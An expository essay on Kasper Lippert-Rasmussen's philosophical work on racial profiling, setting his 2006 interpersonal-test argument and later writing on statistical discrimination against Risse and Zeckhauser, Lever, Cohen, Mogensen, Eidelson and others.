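# Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen on racial profiling and its moral assessment

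## The debate that the 2006 article entered

Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen is a political philosopher and professor of political theory at Aarhus University in Denmark, where he directs a centre for the experimental and philosophical study of discrimination. His most recent books are *Wrongful Discrimination* (2025) and *The Mote and the Beam* (2023), according to the Institute for Futures Studies' *Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen* (2025).

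In 2006 Lippert-Rasmussen published "Racial Profiling Versus Community", an article on a police practice that philosophers had only recently begun to debate. In racial profiling, the police scrutinize members of a racial or ethnic group more closely because they expect that group to be over-represented among offenders. A stop based partly on race and partly on conduct also counts.

Statistical profiling differs from using a witness's description. When a mugging victim describes the attacker as South Asian, police use race to narrow the search for one offender. The Oxford philosopher Andreas Mogensen points out in *Racial Profiling and Cumulative Injustice* that they can do this while believing that South Asians commit fewer muggings than other people. The political philosopher Annabelle Lever (2007), in *Exchange*, a journal symposium on profiling, calls the statistical practice preventive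 profiling, in which police act on figures about who is likely to commit a crime before they have a particular crime to solve.

Profiling of this sort is a form of statistical discrimination, which means treating a person differently because of what is statistically true of a group they belong to. Insurers do this when they charge young men more for car insurance, and states do it when they use age to decide who may vote. Mogensen observes that most people accept both, although nobody chooses their age. An objection to profiling therefore has to show more than that the police generalise, so Lever, in *Racial Profiling and the Political Philosophy of Race*, looks for what is wrong with racial generalisations in police work in particular.

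Mogensen credits Lippert-Rasmussen's 2006 article with the idealised case on which philosophers tend to concentrate, called unalloyed racial profiling. Such profiling rests on accurate statistics, is free of prejudice, uses acceptable police methods, enforces justified laws and reduces crime. The definition does not require a just society, and the philosophers have in mind police who profile this way in a country with a long history of racism.

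Real profiling seldom looks like this. Officers may act on prejudice, or on arrest figures that earlier profiling has skewed, and some abuse the people they stop. In 1992 police in Maryland stopped Robert Wilkins, a black public defender on his way home from a funeral, for driving at 60 in a 55-mph zone. They made him and his relatives stand in the rain while dogs searched the car and found nothing. Lever suggests, roughly, that philosophers set such cases aside because they are plainly wrong without any philosophical argument. Philosophers want to know whether any objection to profiling would remain if the police corrected these faults. Many people seem to think one would. In a 2004 Gallup poll that Mogensen cites, 67 percent of Americans said that police may never treat race as a predictor of crime when deciding which motorists to stop. Mogensen concedes that some opponents may simply think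 adequate reform impossible.

### Risse and Zeckhauser's defence

Two years before Lippert-Rasmussen's article, the philosopher Mathias Risse and the economist Richard Zeckhauser published *Racial Profiling* (2004), the defence of the practice that most later writers answer. They start from two empirical assumptions. The first is that membership of certain racial groups correlates significantly with a tendency to commit certain crimes. The second is that stopping or searching members of those groups at a higher rate eliminates more crime than other measures would for the same money and disruption.

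Even if race correlates with crime, profiling might not help the police. It adds nothing if race predicts crime only because it goes along with other things that they can observe directly. Risse and Zeckhauser mention a 2003 newspaper report that Massachusetts police were far more likely to search the cars of black and Hispanic drivers they had pulled over, while white drivers more often faced drug charges after a search. They hold that if either assumption fails, the moral question disappears, because there is no reason to profile in the first place. In the working-paper version, *Racial Profiling*, Risse and Zeckhauser (2003) had allowed that this "may well be the case". They also set aside police abuse, and any searching of minorities beyond what is useful against crime, as wrongs with their own remedies.

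The remaining argument is utilitarian and adds up effects on everybody's welfare. The legal scholar Randall Kennedy had reasoned in the same way and concluded against profiling. In *Suspect Policy* (The New Republic, 1999), he granted that young black men commit a disproportionate share of American street crime, but he thought that defenders of profiling left out how much resentment it breeds and how much trust in the police it destroys.

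Risse and Zeckhauser agree that these harms count, but ask how much of them profiling causes. They argue that the calculation should include only incremental harm, the difference that profiling makes when everything else stays the same, and they estimate it with two thought experiments. In the first, the United States has no racism or racial disparities, and they conjecture that police use of race would offend nobody. In the second, a court ruling ends profiling in the actual United States, and they think resentment and distrust would hardly fall because the racism behind them would remain.

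They infer from this that the harm of profiling is largely expressive. Expressive harm is, broadly, harm that comes from what a practice conveys or calls to mind about a group. Risse and Zeckhauser define it causally, so that a practice does expressive harm when the hurt comes mainly from harm that people have suffered through something else. A neo-Nazi march, for example, hurts Holocaust survivors because of what other Nazis did, even if the marchers do nothing except march. On this account, profiling is a focal point for injustices that mostly happen elsewhere. Lever calls this the expressive harm thesis.

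Risse and Zeckhauser attribute most of the harm to background racism, so the harm that profiling itself adds may be outweighed by the crime it prevents. They think the balance could favour searches for contraband in certain neighbourhoods, but probably not drug searches on the New Jersey Turnpike. They admit that they cannot see how anyone would prove or disprove that the added harm is modest.

Their method also has a difficulty. They suggest that the harms of different forms of racism may be subadditive, meaning that removing one form leaves people only slightly better off while the others persist. But then discrimination in hiring or in schools would also seem to do little harm if one examined each alone and held the rest fixed. They answer that profiling, unlike other racist practices, can benefit society as a whole. That may well be true, but it concerns the benefits of profiling, and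 the worry was about how they measure its harms.

A policy can pass a utilitarian test and still violate rights. Risse and Zeckhauser take the relevant wrong to be pejorative discrimination, roughly differential treatment that has either the aim or the effect of keeping an oppressive relationship between groups in place. If policymakers want only to reduce crime, the aim is missing. To show that the effect is missing too, they return to the expressive harm thesis, which holds that the harm of profiling stems from an existing oppressive relationship and does not contribute to it. This step matters because they concede that if profiling were pejorative discrimination, the right against it would limit how the state may pursue security, and a gain in security could not simply outweigh that right.

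Risse and Zeckhauser treat fairness separately. Profiling makes some people contribute more than others to security, which everyone enjoys, but a military draft also places unequal burdens on those drafted, and a new runway does the same to the people who live beside it. They see no unfairness if citizens broadly accept that such burdens work to society's advantage across many public goods, and if the burdens are bearable and democratically imposed. In a less harmonious society, they think profiling would be fair if either the group with the extra burden gains on balance from the security it helps to produce, or the state compensates everyone whom the police screen but do not arrest.

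Risse and Zeckhauser believe that black Americans meet the net-benefit condition, since most crimes by black offenders have black victims and closer policing may deter young people from crime. They would not justify profiling on this ground alone against a community's wishes, because that would be paternalistic, but they think it answers the complaint of unfairness, though it does so only in part. State troopers in New Jersey stopped Elmo Randolph, a black dentist, more than fifty times between 1991 and 2000, and by his account never gave him a ticket. Risse and Zeckhauser say that even without any abuse, the stops plausibly bring Randolph no benefit, so imposing them on him would require an urgent need to fight crime. The argument also does not apply to Arab travellers at airports, because the extra screening does not especially protect them.

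### Lever's objections and Risse's reply

Lever, in *Why racial profiling is hard to justify* (2005), denied that profiling merely reflects a racism located elsewhere. Her comparison, which MIT OpenCourseWare's *Racial Profiling* (2014), a set of course notes, quotes at length, is with flashing. In a sexist society the fear a flasher causes does not express some other harm; flashing is one of the forms that sexism takes. Profiling likewise links black people with crime in public, and so feeds the attitudes that Risse and Zeckhauser treat as background. (This part of her case has less hold on profiling that the police keep secret.)

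She also thought the incremental harm was larger than they supposed. A black driver may fear being killed by the police even when the officer is polite, and the prospect of being stopped makes it harder to live in or visit white neighbourhoods. She asked why, if a search is such a small thing, innocent white people should not submit to random searches too. Risse and Zeckhauser had already considered searching everyone, which they thought workable at airports but hopeless on highways. They would rather spend the extra money on reducing racism.

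In *Racial Profiling*, a working paper answering two critics, Risse (2006) defended the central arguments. The details below come from Lever's 2007 rejoinder to the version Risse published that year. Risse replied that Lever had misread the thesis, which does not require profiling to be free of racism. He argued that profiling could be a large part of American racism and most of the harm of profiling could still derive from the other parts. He proposed counting that harm as smaller than it may appear, not ignoring it. He added that police abuse would continue if profiling stopped, and that white people do not mind being profiled, which suggests that the problem is society's low esteem for some groups.

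Lever accepted the correction about her reading but kept her objections. She thinks Risse asked the wrong question about white people, because few of them mind being classed as white, but many would mind being classed with a group that the police believe is especially prone to crime. The usual evidence for Risse's side is the hunt for the Washington-area sniper in 2002, when the authorities wrongly expected a lone white man and white people did not protest. But very few people fit the profile of a serial killer. In her later chapter, Lever imagines that white people are more likely to drive drunk and that the police use whiteness, together with leaving a bar, as grounds for a stop. She expects a great deal of protest. Both her prediction and Risse's are guesses, but hers concerns a case much closer to ordinary street policing.

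Lever's other objection would apply even if Risse were right about causes. She borrows an example from the philosopher Sally Haslanger, in which a hospital runs short of sterile gloves. Patients with weak immune systems have a special claim to the gloves, because an infection that others would easily survive may kill them. Lever argues that, similarly, a harm of a given size needs more justification when it falls on people who already suffer unjustly. Risse and Zeckhauser use background racism to decide which harms to subtract, but then give it no role in weighing the harms that remain. Risse conceded that he and Zeckhauser might have underestimated the incremental harm. Lever would allow profiling as an extraordinary measure, with special regulation and compensation, but not as a normal part of policing.

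### Who bears the cost: a hypothetical city

A hypothetical city illustrates the disagreement about fairness. The example is adapted from *Against Prediction*, a book by the legal scholar Bernard Harcourt, as summarised in Diggit Magazine's *The irrationality of ethnic profiling*. The city has a minority of 200,000 people, of whom 8 percent are offenders, and a majority of 800,000, of whom 6 percent are. The police can make 10,000 searches, and a search of an offender always succeeds.

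| Searches of minority members | Offenders found | Share of innocent minority searched | Share of innocent majority searched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 (random searching) | 640 | 1% | 1% |
| 2,500 (the minority's share of offenders) | 650 | 1.25% | 0.94% |
| 4,000 | 680 | 2% | 0.75% |
| 10,000 | 800 | 5% | 0% |

Under the policy that gives the minority 4,000 searches, the police find 40 more offenders than they would by searching at random. Because the number of searches is fixed, they also search 40 fewer innocent people. A utilitarian who counts every search alike sees both changes as improvements. But the police search 1,840 more innocent members of the minority, or 46 for each additional offender found, and 1,880 fewer innocent members of the majority. Any complaint about the policy has to be about this shift in which innocent people are searched.

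One possible standard is that innocent people in every group should be equally likely to be searched. Only random searching meets it. Another would match a group's share of searches to its share of offenders, which gives the 2,500 in the table. Risse and Zeckhauser mention both standards and say that neither follows from the aim of catching criminals. They do not recommend the last row either, because a majority that the police never searched would get what they call a "free crime".

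Their own net-benefit condition depends on who the victims are, which the table does not show. The policy catches 160 more minority offenders and 120 fewer majority offenders. If people mostly victimise their own group, the minority gains protection in return for its burden and the majority loses some protection. If the police are looking for drugs on a road through majority suburbs, innocent minority drivers bear the burden and the benefit goes largely to others. Lever suspects that real profiling is more like the second case. In a neighbourhood where most people are black, looking for a young black man hardly narrows the search, so race is useful to the police mainly where black people are few. Risse and Zeckhauser had already argued that few neighbourhoods are so isolated, and that offenders move about. Even if people mostly victimise their own group, the gain goes to the minority as a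 whole, and an innocent young man whom the police keep stopping may see little of it.

Profiling might not reduce crime. According to Diggit Magazine, Harcourt argues that people respond to their chances of being caught, so lighter scrutiny may lead more of the majority to offend. If one more majority member in every thousand committed crimes, that would make 800 new offenders, and the minority's offending rate would have to fall by 0.4 percentage points to offset them. If profiling does not curb crime, Risse and Zeckhauser's defence of it fails by their own account.

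Even if crime falls and the minority shares in the gain, whether its doubled risk of a search is fair depends a good deal on why the minority offends at 8 percent. Risse and Zeckhauser think it plausible that discrimination partly causes such differences, and they want society to remove the causes while the police continue to use the statistic. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's summary, Lever's 2005 article holds that those who benefit from systematic racism should bear the costs of the crime it produces. A majority that helped create the difference in offending, and could do more to reduce it, is in an awkward position when it defends the policy to the people being searched. Lippert-Rasmussen's article examined this problem using the philosopher G. A. Cohen's interpersonal test, which is a test of whether an argument for a policy still justifies it when a particular group states it to another.

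## The 2006 argument: what the majority can say to those it burdens

G. A. Cohen, a political philosopher at Oxford, devised the interpersonal test for an argument about income tax. In 1988 the British government cut the top rate from 60 to 40 percent. Supporters of the cut said that talented people work harder when they keep more of their pay, and that the poor end up better off as a result. Cohen (1991), in *Incentives, Inequality, and Community*, a set of lectures he gave at Stanford, did not dispute the economics. He asked how the argument would sound if a rich person put it to a poor one. (Lippert-Rasmussen was one of the many people he thanked for comments on drafts.)

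How acceptable an argument is often depends on who makes it. In one of Cohen's examples, two men want the same fishing rod, one for fun and the other to catch his next meal. The hungry man may generously give it up because the man who fishes for fun would take the disappointment worse. The argument is much less attractive if the man who would be more disappointed cites his own touchiness to claim the rod.

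Cohen's main example is the argument that parents should pay a kidnapper because children should be with their parents and this kidnapper will not return their child unless they pay. A friend of the family could make this argument in good faith, and Cohen thinks it is often right to pay, despite the danger of encouraging other kidnappers. If the kidnapper makes it, the premises are still true and the conclusion still follows, but he ought to be ashamed, because he is the one making the second premise true. The parents can ask him why he is doing that, and he cannot justify it.

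Cohen puts the talented rich in a similar position, though he does not think they are as bad as kidnappers. They warn that the poor will suffer if the tax goes up, but this is true only because they would then choose to work less. A poor person can ask why they would work less when they would still be much better off than he is. They cannot reply that the poor need them to have high incomes, because their own choice creates that need.

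Most arguments for policies include a prediction of how people will behave. A policy has what Cohen calls a comprehensive justification only if that behaviour is itself justified. To apply the interpersonal test, one imagines any member of society presenting the argument to any other. The argument fails if some speaker would face a demand for justification that he could not meet.

Cohen links the test to justificatory community, in which people accept that others may ask them to justify conduct on which a policy depends. When Harold Wilson was prime minister, British governments defended some economic policies by pointing to how bankers in Zurich would react. Nobody expected ministers to ask the bankers to behave differently, because the bankers were foreigners whom policy simply had to placate. Fellow citizens who treat each other's conduct as something policy must simply accommodate are,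 to that extent, not a community. Lippert-Rasmussen presumably uses the word in this sense in his title, "Racial Profiling Versus Community".

### A reconstruction of the argument

Mogensen reports in a footnote that Lippert-Rasmussen suggested in 2006 that profiling of black Americans fails Cohen's test. The footnote does not give the steps of the argument, so the version below is a reconstruction from Mogensen's report and Cohen's lectures. The argument in the 2006 article may differ.

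1. The case for profiling a minority rests on the fact that its members offend at a higher rate than other people.
2. Injustice that the majority could end helps to keep that rate higher.
3. The majority cannot justify leaving the injustice in place.
4. People who help to make a premise true, and cannot justify doing so, cannot use it to justify a policy to those whom the policy burdens.
5. So the majority cannot justify profiling to the minority by citing the difference in offending, and the usual defence of profiling is not a comprehensive justification.

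The argument applies even if the statistics are accurate, profiling reduces crime, and nobody feels insulted. Since the conversation between majority and minority is imaginary, the majority would have just as much trouble justifying a profile that the police kept secret.

The reconstruction could also explain why few people objected when the authorities looked for a white man during the Washington sniper attacks. If white men are over-represented among serial killers, this is probably not because another group treats white men unjustly.

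Every policy against burglary fails Cohen's test, because it takes as given conduct that burglars cannot justify. Cohen accepts this awkward result in a footnote, where he says that penal policies lack comprehensive justification and that the need for them shows that "all is not well with society". If offenders were the only people whose unjustified conduct contributed to the statistics, profiling would be no worse in this respect than a law against theft. The case against profiling therefore has to rest on the majority's conduct, which the usual defence of profiling leaves out.

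Cohen's wording allows this, because he says that a person who merely helps to make a premise true can be asked to justify it. He also gives the example of a public health system that sells superior care to rich patients. This may benefit poor patients if the fees raise standards for everybody, but only because incomes are already unequal, and the argument for selling the care does not show that this inequality benefits the poor.

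### Whether the majority has an answer

The case for profiling rests by definition on a difference in offending, but whether injustice helps to sustain that difference is an empirical question. Risse and Zeckhauser find it plausible that it does. Lever (2007) cites work by Sampson and Wilson on the rise in crime among young black men in the 1980s. Cities made the decay of inner-city districts worse by enforcing their housing codes laxly and withdrawing public-health and fire-safety services. Lever adds that much violent crime in America comes from fights over the market in cocaine, which she describes as a mostly white, upper-class drug.

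Governments and customers made these choices, and the argument needs choices of this kind. But they do not show how much of the difference would disappear if people chose otherwise. In the hypothetical city, lowering the minority's offending rate from 8 to 7 percent would halve what the police gain by directing 4,000 searches at the minority, from 40 extra offenders to 20. The majority could still cite the remaining difference in good conscience, but only to defend a policy with half the benefit.

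A defender of profiling might reply that offenders make the statistic true by choosing to commit crimes, but the majority can be answerable for it too. The majority also cannot tell an innocent man that he brought the search on himself, and most members of a profiled group are not offenders. Lever cites an estimate that the police arrest about 2 percent of black Americans in a given year.

It is less clear who "the majority" is. A kidnapper can release the child, but no single voter can repair a whole district's housing. Cohen has the same problem with the rich, since no single executive makes it true that talented people would work less. He answers by imagining a large band of kidnappers, each of whom could truthfully say that the child would remain captive even if he quit, which does not justify his part in the kidnapping.

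The comparison suits people who take part in an injustice or vote to keep it, but not someone who has campaigned for reform and lost, or who arrived in the country last year. If a man the police have searched asks such a person why the difference persists, she has an answer. But Cohen's test requires that every member of society be able to use the argument, so the argument fails if many others have no answer.

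A bigger difficulty is time, since a majority that began tomorrow might need a generation to undo the effects of bad housing and schools. Cohen faults people only for what they are unwilling to do, not for what they are unable to do. A majority that was doing all it reasonably could might tell the minority that it was removing the causes of the difference in offending, and that until it finished, both groups had to take that difference as given.

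Risse and Zeckhauser defend profiling as compatible with far-reaching measures against racial inequality. A society that did both might pass the test, but it would fail if it began the searches and postponed the measures. Lever worries that profiling makes white people complacent about the causes of crime. If she is right, the searches themselves make the measures less likely.

The majority might also say that repairing the minority's neighbourhoods would cost too much. Cohen accepts that people may favour their own interests to some reasonable extent, but he doubts that this could justify the gap between rich and poor in Britain. He says his criticism no longer applies if the rich add that they deserve their high incomes or are entitled to them. The majority could similarly deny that it has a duty to repair the minority's neighbourhoods. That would make its defence of profiling consistent,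 but it would have to defend the denial to the people who live there. Risse and Zeckhauser could not help it defend that denial, because they think society should remove the causes.

### Victims of crime in the profiled group

Black Americans seem to be disproportionately likely to be victims of violent crime. Suppose that a black woman whose street has had several shootings wants the police to search more young black men. She can tell an innocent young man that nobody with the power to remove the causes of the crime will do so soon, and that the searches protect both of them in the meantime. He may disagree, but he cannot accuse her of creating the situation she describes, because she did not run down the housing or close the fire station.

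On Cohen's account, the poor have a reason to accept the inequality because they can treat the intentions of the rich as given. The rich need a justification for imposing it, since they cannot treat their own intentions as given. Similarly, a minority might have good reason to accept profiling even if the majority had no adequate justification for imposing it.

A majority cannot avoid the problem by citing black victims of crime. A kidnapper who tells parents to pay for their child's sake is right about what is good for the child, but this does not improve his own position. If the minority asked for the searches through its own representatives, the majority's position would be better, but the majority would still owe an explanation of why the minority had to ask. Lever doubts that profiling is usually meant to protect black victims. She thinks its purpose is more often to make white neighbourhoods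 feel secure, and that police who cared about black victims would focus on black people as potential victims rather than as potential offenders.

### Whether failing the test makes profiling wrong

The kidnapper example shows that a policy can fail the interpersonal test and still be right. The parents should often pay, although not everybody involved can decently use the argument for paying. Cohen says that "they will do B" may justify our doing A without justifying it comprehensively. Failing the test shows that the people mentioned in the argument are, in that respect, out of community with one another. He says it is a separate question whether they ought to be in community. He thinks, though he does not defend this view in the lectures, that a society is less democratic if some people's unjustifiable conduct sets the terms on which everyone makes policy.

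The failure seems more serious for profiling than for the ransom. The parents decide to pay, but they did not make paying necessary. A majority that adopts profiling helps to create the problem, chooses the remedy and puts most of the burden on others, so its position is closer to the kidnapper's than to the parents'. This is a reason to think profiling under such conditions is pro tanto wrong, meaning wrong in one respect, though the protection of victims could still outweigh that wrong.

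The embarrassment of the majority's argument is a weaker reason for abolishing profiling than it may appear. If the majority stopped the searches but left housing and schools as they were, it would no longer need the argument, but it would still be committing the injustice that made the argument embarrassing. Crime might also rise in the neighbourhoods that suffer most from it. The more direct conclusion is that the majority should end the injustice.

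The argument also applies to policies that do not use race. A city may send extra patrols to a poor district because burglary is common there, and official neglect may have contributed to the burglary. The officials responsible for the neglect could not present the burglary rate to the residents as a fixed fact, even if everyone in the city were of the same race. Most people would want the officials to end the neglect but keep the patrols. Anyone who thinks profiling is wrong because it uses race will need a different argument.

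### Risse, Eidelson and Bou-Habib

For discussion of Lippert-Rasmussen's suggestion, Mogensen refers readers to Risse's 2007 reply to his critics, two pages of a 2015 book by the legal scholar Benjamin Eidelson, and an article by the political theorist Paul Bou-Habib. Risse's 2006 working paper answered two critics, Lever and, presumably, Lippert-Rasmussen. *We Will Find the Black Man Who Did This*, Thomsen's 2011 doctoral thesis on discrimination in criminal justice, lists only their two articles as responses to Risse and Zeckhauser before 2007.

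Risse's reply to Lever also bears on the interpersonal test. In a sentence she quotes, he says that the case for profiling depends on whether others could complain if society made no strong effort against crime. This gives a majority that is in the wrong a good reason to keep policing, because potential victims would suffer if it stopped. But it does not help the majority explain to the people it searches why the difference in offending persists.

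Mogensen cites the same two pages of Eidelson for the idea that people object to race in particular as a basis for criminal profiling. According to Mogensen, Eidelson himself objects to unalloyed profiling because of harms that arise only when the public knows about it. He accepts that secret profiling could in principle be permissible, whereas on the reconstruction above, secrecy would make no difference.

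Bou-Habib (2011), in *Racial Profiling and Background Injustice*, starts from the intuition that profiling is more troubling when the group already suffers from background injustice, and compares three explanations. On the responsibility-based account, profiling is worse if the group's higher offending rate results from injustices that other groups in society are responsible for. On the expressive-harm account, it is worse if it makes the people profiled resentful by making background injustice vivid to them. Bou-Habib finds problems with both and proposes a humiliation-based account, on which profiling under background injustice puts people in a situation where they cannot avoid appearing to onlookers in a demeaning way.

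His abstract does not attribute the responsibility-based account to anyone. That account is close to the reconstruction of Lippert-Rasmussen's argument, but the two can have different implications. If a majority caused the difference in offending and is now doing everything it can to remove it, the difference still results from injustices the majority is responsible for, so profiling remains more troubling on the responsibility-based account than it would otherwise be. Under the interpersonal test, the majority may by then have an answer to those it burdens. Sykes (2023), in a student essay, attributes the expressive-harm account to Risse and Zeckhauser, who used the idea to defend profiling.

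The humiliation-based account fits a roadside search well. Drivers who pass a man standing beside a patrol car may assume he was speeding if he is white, but some may assume something worse if he is black, and he can do nothing about it however polite the officer is. Sykes objects that the account depends on perceptions, so profiling would not be wrong if onlookers did not see the person in a demeaning way. This objection is less damaging than it sounds, because Bou-Habib set out to explain why background injustice makes profiling worse, and demeaning assumptions are more common where such injustice exists.

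The account is harder to apply to a stop that only the officers and the driver see. Suppose the police stop a black driver alone on an empty road at night, and he never learns that his race played a part. He has no particular reason to resent profiling. If background injustice still makes this stop worse, the responsibility-based account is the only one of the three that readily explains why.

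## Whether accurate profiling can wrong a person: his work from 2007 to 2021

From 2007 onwards, Lippert-Rasmussen examined the complaints that a profiled individual may have, whatever the majority can say to his group. A driver whom the police stop on an empty road because of his race might object that he did not choose his race, or that the officer should have looked at him rather than at a statistic. Lippert-Rasmussen thinks that several of these complaints prove less than people suppose. Philosophy 247, a podcast on which he appeared, gives the example of airport security officers who stop young men of Middle Eastern appearance but wave through elderly white women travelling with their grandchildren. This practice seems both rational and offensive. On the programme, he took the view that profiling is necessary and pervasive, and that only some kinds of it are objectionable.

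To find out which kinds, he compares police profiling with other forms of statistical discrimination. Lever explains that this method is attractive because a philosopher who compares jobs, insurance and policing can see how far a moral judgement generalises and whether an emotive example has distorted it.

### Traits that nobody chooses

"Nothing Personal", Lippert-Rasmussen's 2007 article on statistical discrimination, discusses a principle of choice. Charpentier (2022) states the principle in *Quantifying fairness and discrimination in predictive models*, writing that people should not be treated disadvantageously because of something that does not reflect their own choices. This would explain why so many people object to discrimination by race, sex or genes. Under the principle, an insurer may charge a man more for his speeding convictions, since he chose to speed, but not for being a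 man.

Mogensen cites the article for two widely accepted practices that do not fit the principle: higher car-insurance premiums for young men and a minimum driving age. States set the minimum age because younger people are on average less responsible, although a careful fifteen-year-old cannot change his age.

The driving age is the weaker example, because everyone is too young to drive at some point, so the rule treats people alike over a whole life, which a rule based on race does not. Car insurance is closer to profiling, but it is more disputed than the example requires. The European Union has banned different prices for men and women since the end of 2012, and Mogensen reports that nine American states prohibit them outright. He thinks that a man who pays more than a woman, when the insurer knows nothing about his driving, is treated somewhat unfairly, though not enough to make the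 practice wrong overall. If he is right, the examples show that breaching the principle of choice is often a small matter, not that the principle is false. An opponent of profiling would then need a more serious objection.

Another problem is which traits the principle covers. Charpentier asks what it implies about religion. Because people can leave a religion, the principle might allow the police to profile Muslims but not Arabs, a result few opponents of profiling would want.

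### What it means to treat someone as an individual

The other complaint has support in *Miller v. Johnson* (1995), where the United States Supreme Court described treating citizens as individuals, and not as components of a racial or religious class, as the heart of the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. In "We Are All Different" (2011), Lippert-Rasmussen asked what a right to be treated as an individual could amount to. By his definition, quoted in Munch and Knudsen's *Treating People as Individuals and as Members of Groups*, one person treats another as an individual if and only if the treatment is informed by all the relevant information that is reasonably available, whether statistical or not.

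On this definition, an officer who stops a man because of his race, and ignores his hospital uniform and the child asleep in the back, fails to treat him as an individual, but so does an officer who ignores a reliable statistic. Police watching a fast road at night can learn very little about any driver before they stop him, and they meet the standard if they use what little they have, including race. The right to be treated as an individual therefore protects people against careless policing but gives them no claim against unalloyed profiling as such. This fits Lippert-Rasmussen's wider view that statistical discrimination is not objectionable in itself.

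Munch and Knudsen test the definition on a college application. Parker, the head of admissions, discards Muhammad's application because the name suggests a racial group with a higher crime rate. Parker has Muhammad's CV but barely looks at it, so by Lippert-Rasmussen's definition he fails to treat Muhammad as an individual. If the CV had contained nothing about Muhammad's character and Parker had no way of finding out more, he would have used all the information available to him, but the rejection would still look wrong to most people.

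Eidelson raised the related objection that Lippert-Rasmussen had turned a complaint about a particular wrong way of relating to someone into a general demand to be conscientious about evidence. A mechanic who skips half the tests on a car is also careless with evidence, but nobody accuses him of failing to respect the car's individuality. The objection would be damaging if Lippert-Rasmussen were trying to show that the complaint is justified, but it is less damaging because he doubts that the complaint rules out using statistics in the first place.

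Eidelson proposes that treating people as individuals means treating them as autonomous when that is appropriate. On this view, an officer who takes race as decisive evidence of what a man will do overlooks that the choice is the man's. Munch and Knudsen reply that one can disregard a person's autonomy without disregarding his individuality, for instance by wrongfully locking him up. They appeal to agency instead, and argue that we disregard a person's individuality if we judge him by a social category without any evidence that tracks his beliefs, desires or intentions. A stop based on race alone would fail this standard, but one based on both race and odd behaviour might pass, and police who profile often use both.

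In *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals*, Beeghly considers the theory that stereotyping is wrong if and only if it fails to treat persons as individuals, and argues that the theory is inadequate on every interpretation. That makes the demand to treat people as individuals a weak argument against profiling, even for philosophers who do not share Lippert-Rasmussen's tolerance of statistics.

### Harm rather than disrespect

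If neither complaint succeeds, something else must explain why so much discrimination is wrong. In *Diskrimination*, an article for the Danish political science journal *Politica*, Lippert-Rasmussen (2007) argues that the features that make an act discrimination are probably not the ones that make it wrong.

He first rejects the idea that discrimination means treating people differently on irrelevant grounds. He imagines a shopkeeper in the American South in the 1950s, not a racist himself, who hires a white applicant over a black one because many customers would otherwise stay away. Race is relevant to the shop's income, but the shopkeeper still discriminates. By the same reasoning, profiling could still be discrimination even if accurate crime statistics made race relevant to the police.

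Lippert-Rasmussen defines discrimination as treating someone worse than others because they belong to a socially salient group, roughly one that shapes how people deal with each other. The act must also either be of a common type that leaves the group's members worse off than other people, or be motivated by hostility, a belief that the group has lower status, or a wish to keep it apart. Unalloyed profiling is free of prejudice and so lacks these motives, which means it counts as discrimination under this definition only if profiling is common and leaves the group worse off.

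Lippert-Rasmussen examines disrespect more carefully than the other popular explanations of why discrimination is wrong. According to an influential version, a person who discriminates treats the victim as having a lower moral status than the victim has. This fits apartheid South Africa, where officials removed black people from parks reserved for whites, but not men who know that women are their moral equals and still help to maintain a labour market that favours men because it suits them.

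A defender of the disrespect account may reply that treating people worse than they ought to be treated is itself disrespectful. Lippert-Rasmussen answers that this is circular. We would have to know that an act was wrong before we could call it disrespectful, so the disrespect could not be what made it wrong. The account faces the same dilemma with a police chief who regards all citizens as equals and orders profiling only because it reduces crime. She disrespects nobody in the narrow sense, and we can't tell whether she disrespects anyone in the broad sense until we settle whether profiling is wrong.

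Mogensen offers a way out of the dilemma. He holds that each of us has an interest in controlling how others judge us, and that profiling shows too little respect for that interest. His argument is not circular, because he identifies the interest before reaching any verdict on profiling, although one can ask how important the interest is.

Peter Singer and others have given strong reasons for doubting that all people are moral equals. In a later paper, Lippert-Rasmussen argues that we cannot rule out that they are right, according to Aarhus University's notice of the paper, *Wrongful Discrimination Without Equal, Basic Moral Status*. If they are right, failing to treat people as equals cannot be what makes discrimination wrong. He wants an account of wrongful discrimination that would hold even then.

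Lippert-Rasmussen prefers to start from harm. He observes that people who protest against discrimination seldom concede that it left neither them nor anyone like them worse off. He distinguishes two conceptions of harm. On the first, discrimination harms people if it lowers their quality of life. On the second, it harms them if they end up worse off in some respect, such as income or education, even if their group's solidarity gives them a flourishing social life that makes up for the loss. Some discrimination may be harmless on either conception. For example, an unusual person might respond with more discipline and ambition and gain in the end. Lippert-Rasmussen accepts that such a case may not be morally undesirable at all.

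*Born Free and Equal?* (2014), his book on discrimination, develops the harm-based account, but he does not think harm is all that matters. The title of his paper "Private Discrimination: A Prioritarian, Desert-Accommodating Account" names two further considerations. Prioritarians think that a benefit or loss matters more the worse off its recipient is. Accommodating desert means, roughly, that it also matters whether people deserve what happens to them.

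Two considerations count against profiling. A search matters more if the man searched is already badly off, much as Lever argued against Risse and Zeckhauser, or if he has done nothing to deserve it.

### Profiling that nobody knows about

Secret profiling is the hardest case for an account of this kind. The philosopher David Boonin, whom Mogensen quotes, says that "virtually everyone who opposes racial profiling" would still think it immoral if the police could keep it secret. The case is also realistic. In the 1990s the American authorities introduced a computer system for screening airline passengers and never released most details of its profile, though the Department of Justice insisted that the profile did not include race.

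The legal philosopher Deborah Hellman cannot easily agree with them. She argues that profiling black Americans is wrong because it conveys a demeaning message. Although the policy rests on a statistic, she thinks that, given what race means in America, it also expresses something like the thought that black people are natural criminals. This explains why profiling white serial killers troubles few people, and why a witness's description of a black suspect is different, since it implies nothing about black people in general. Mogensen, however, finds it unclear how a secret policy could convey a demeaning message to anyone, since it has no audience.

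In *Liberals are Making the Wrong Case Against Racial Profiling*, a newspaper-style article about an Arizona immigration law, Eidelson urged opponents to stop arguing about accuracy. He wrote that the law would ostracise innocent Latinos and lend the government's endorsement to hostile stereotypes, even if Latinos were more likely than others to be in the country illegally. Most of these harms depend on the profiling being publicly known, so he accepts that secret profiling could in principle be permissible. He calls this conclusion "striking" and does not think there is a persuasive case for secret profiling in the real world.

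A harm-based account explains more than Hellman's, because being searched is bad even for people who never learn the reason. In the hypothetical city, secrecy would not spare any innocent member of the minority a search, give back the time it took, or make the encounter less frightening. Police have also killed drivers during some American traffic stops. On the broader conception of harm, a man whom the police only watch more closely is also worse off in one respect, because he has less privacy.

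Mogensen grants that these harms are serious but doubts that they explain the whole objection. He imagines a place where the police use minor traffic offences as a pretext to look for evidence of worse ones. A new law requires drivers to signal when they change lanes. A neighbouring state already has such a law, but black drivers have fewer relatives there and so less practice in obeying it. They break the new law more often, so the police stop them more often. Mogensen expects few people to regard these extra stops as an injustice of the same kind or size as profiling.

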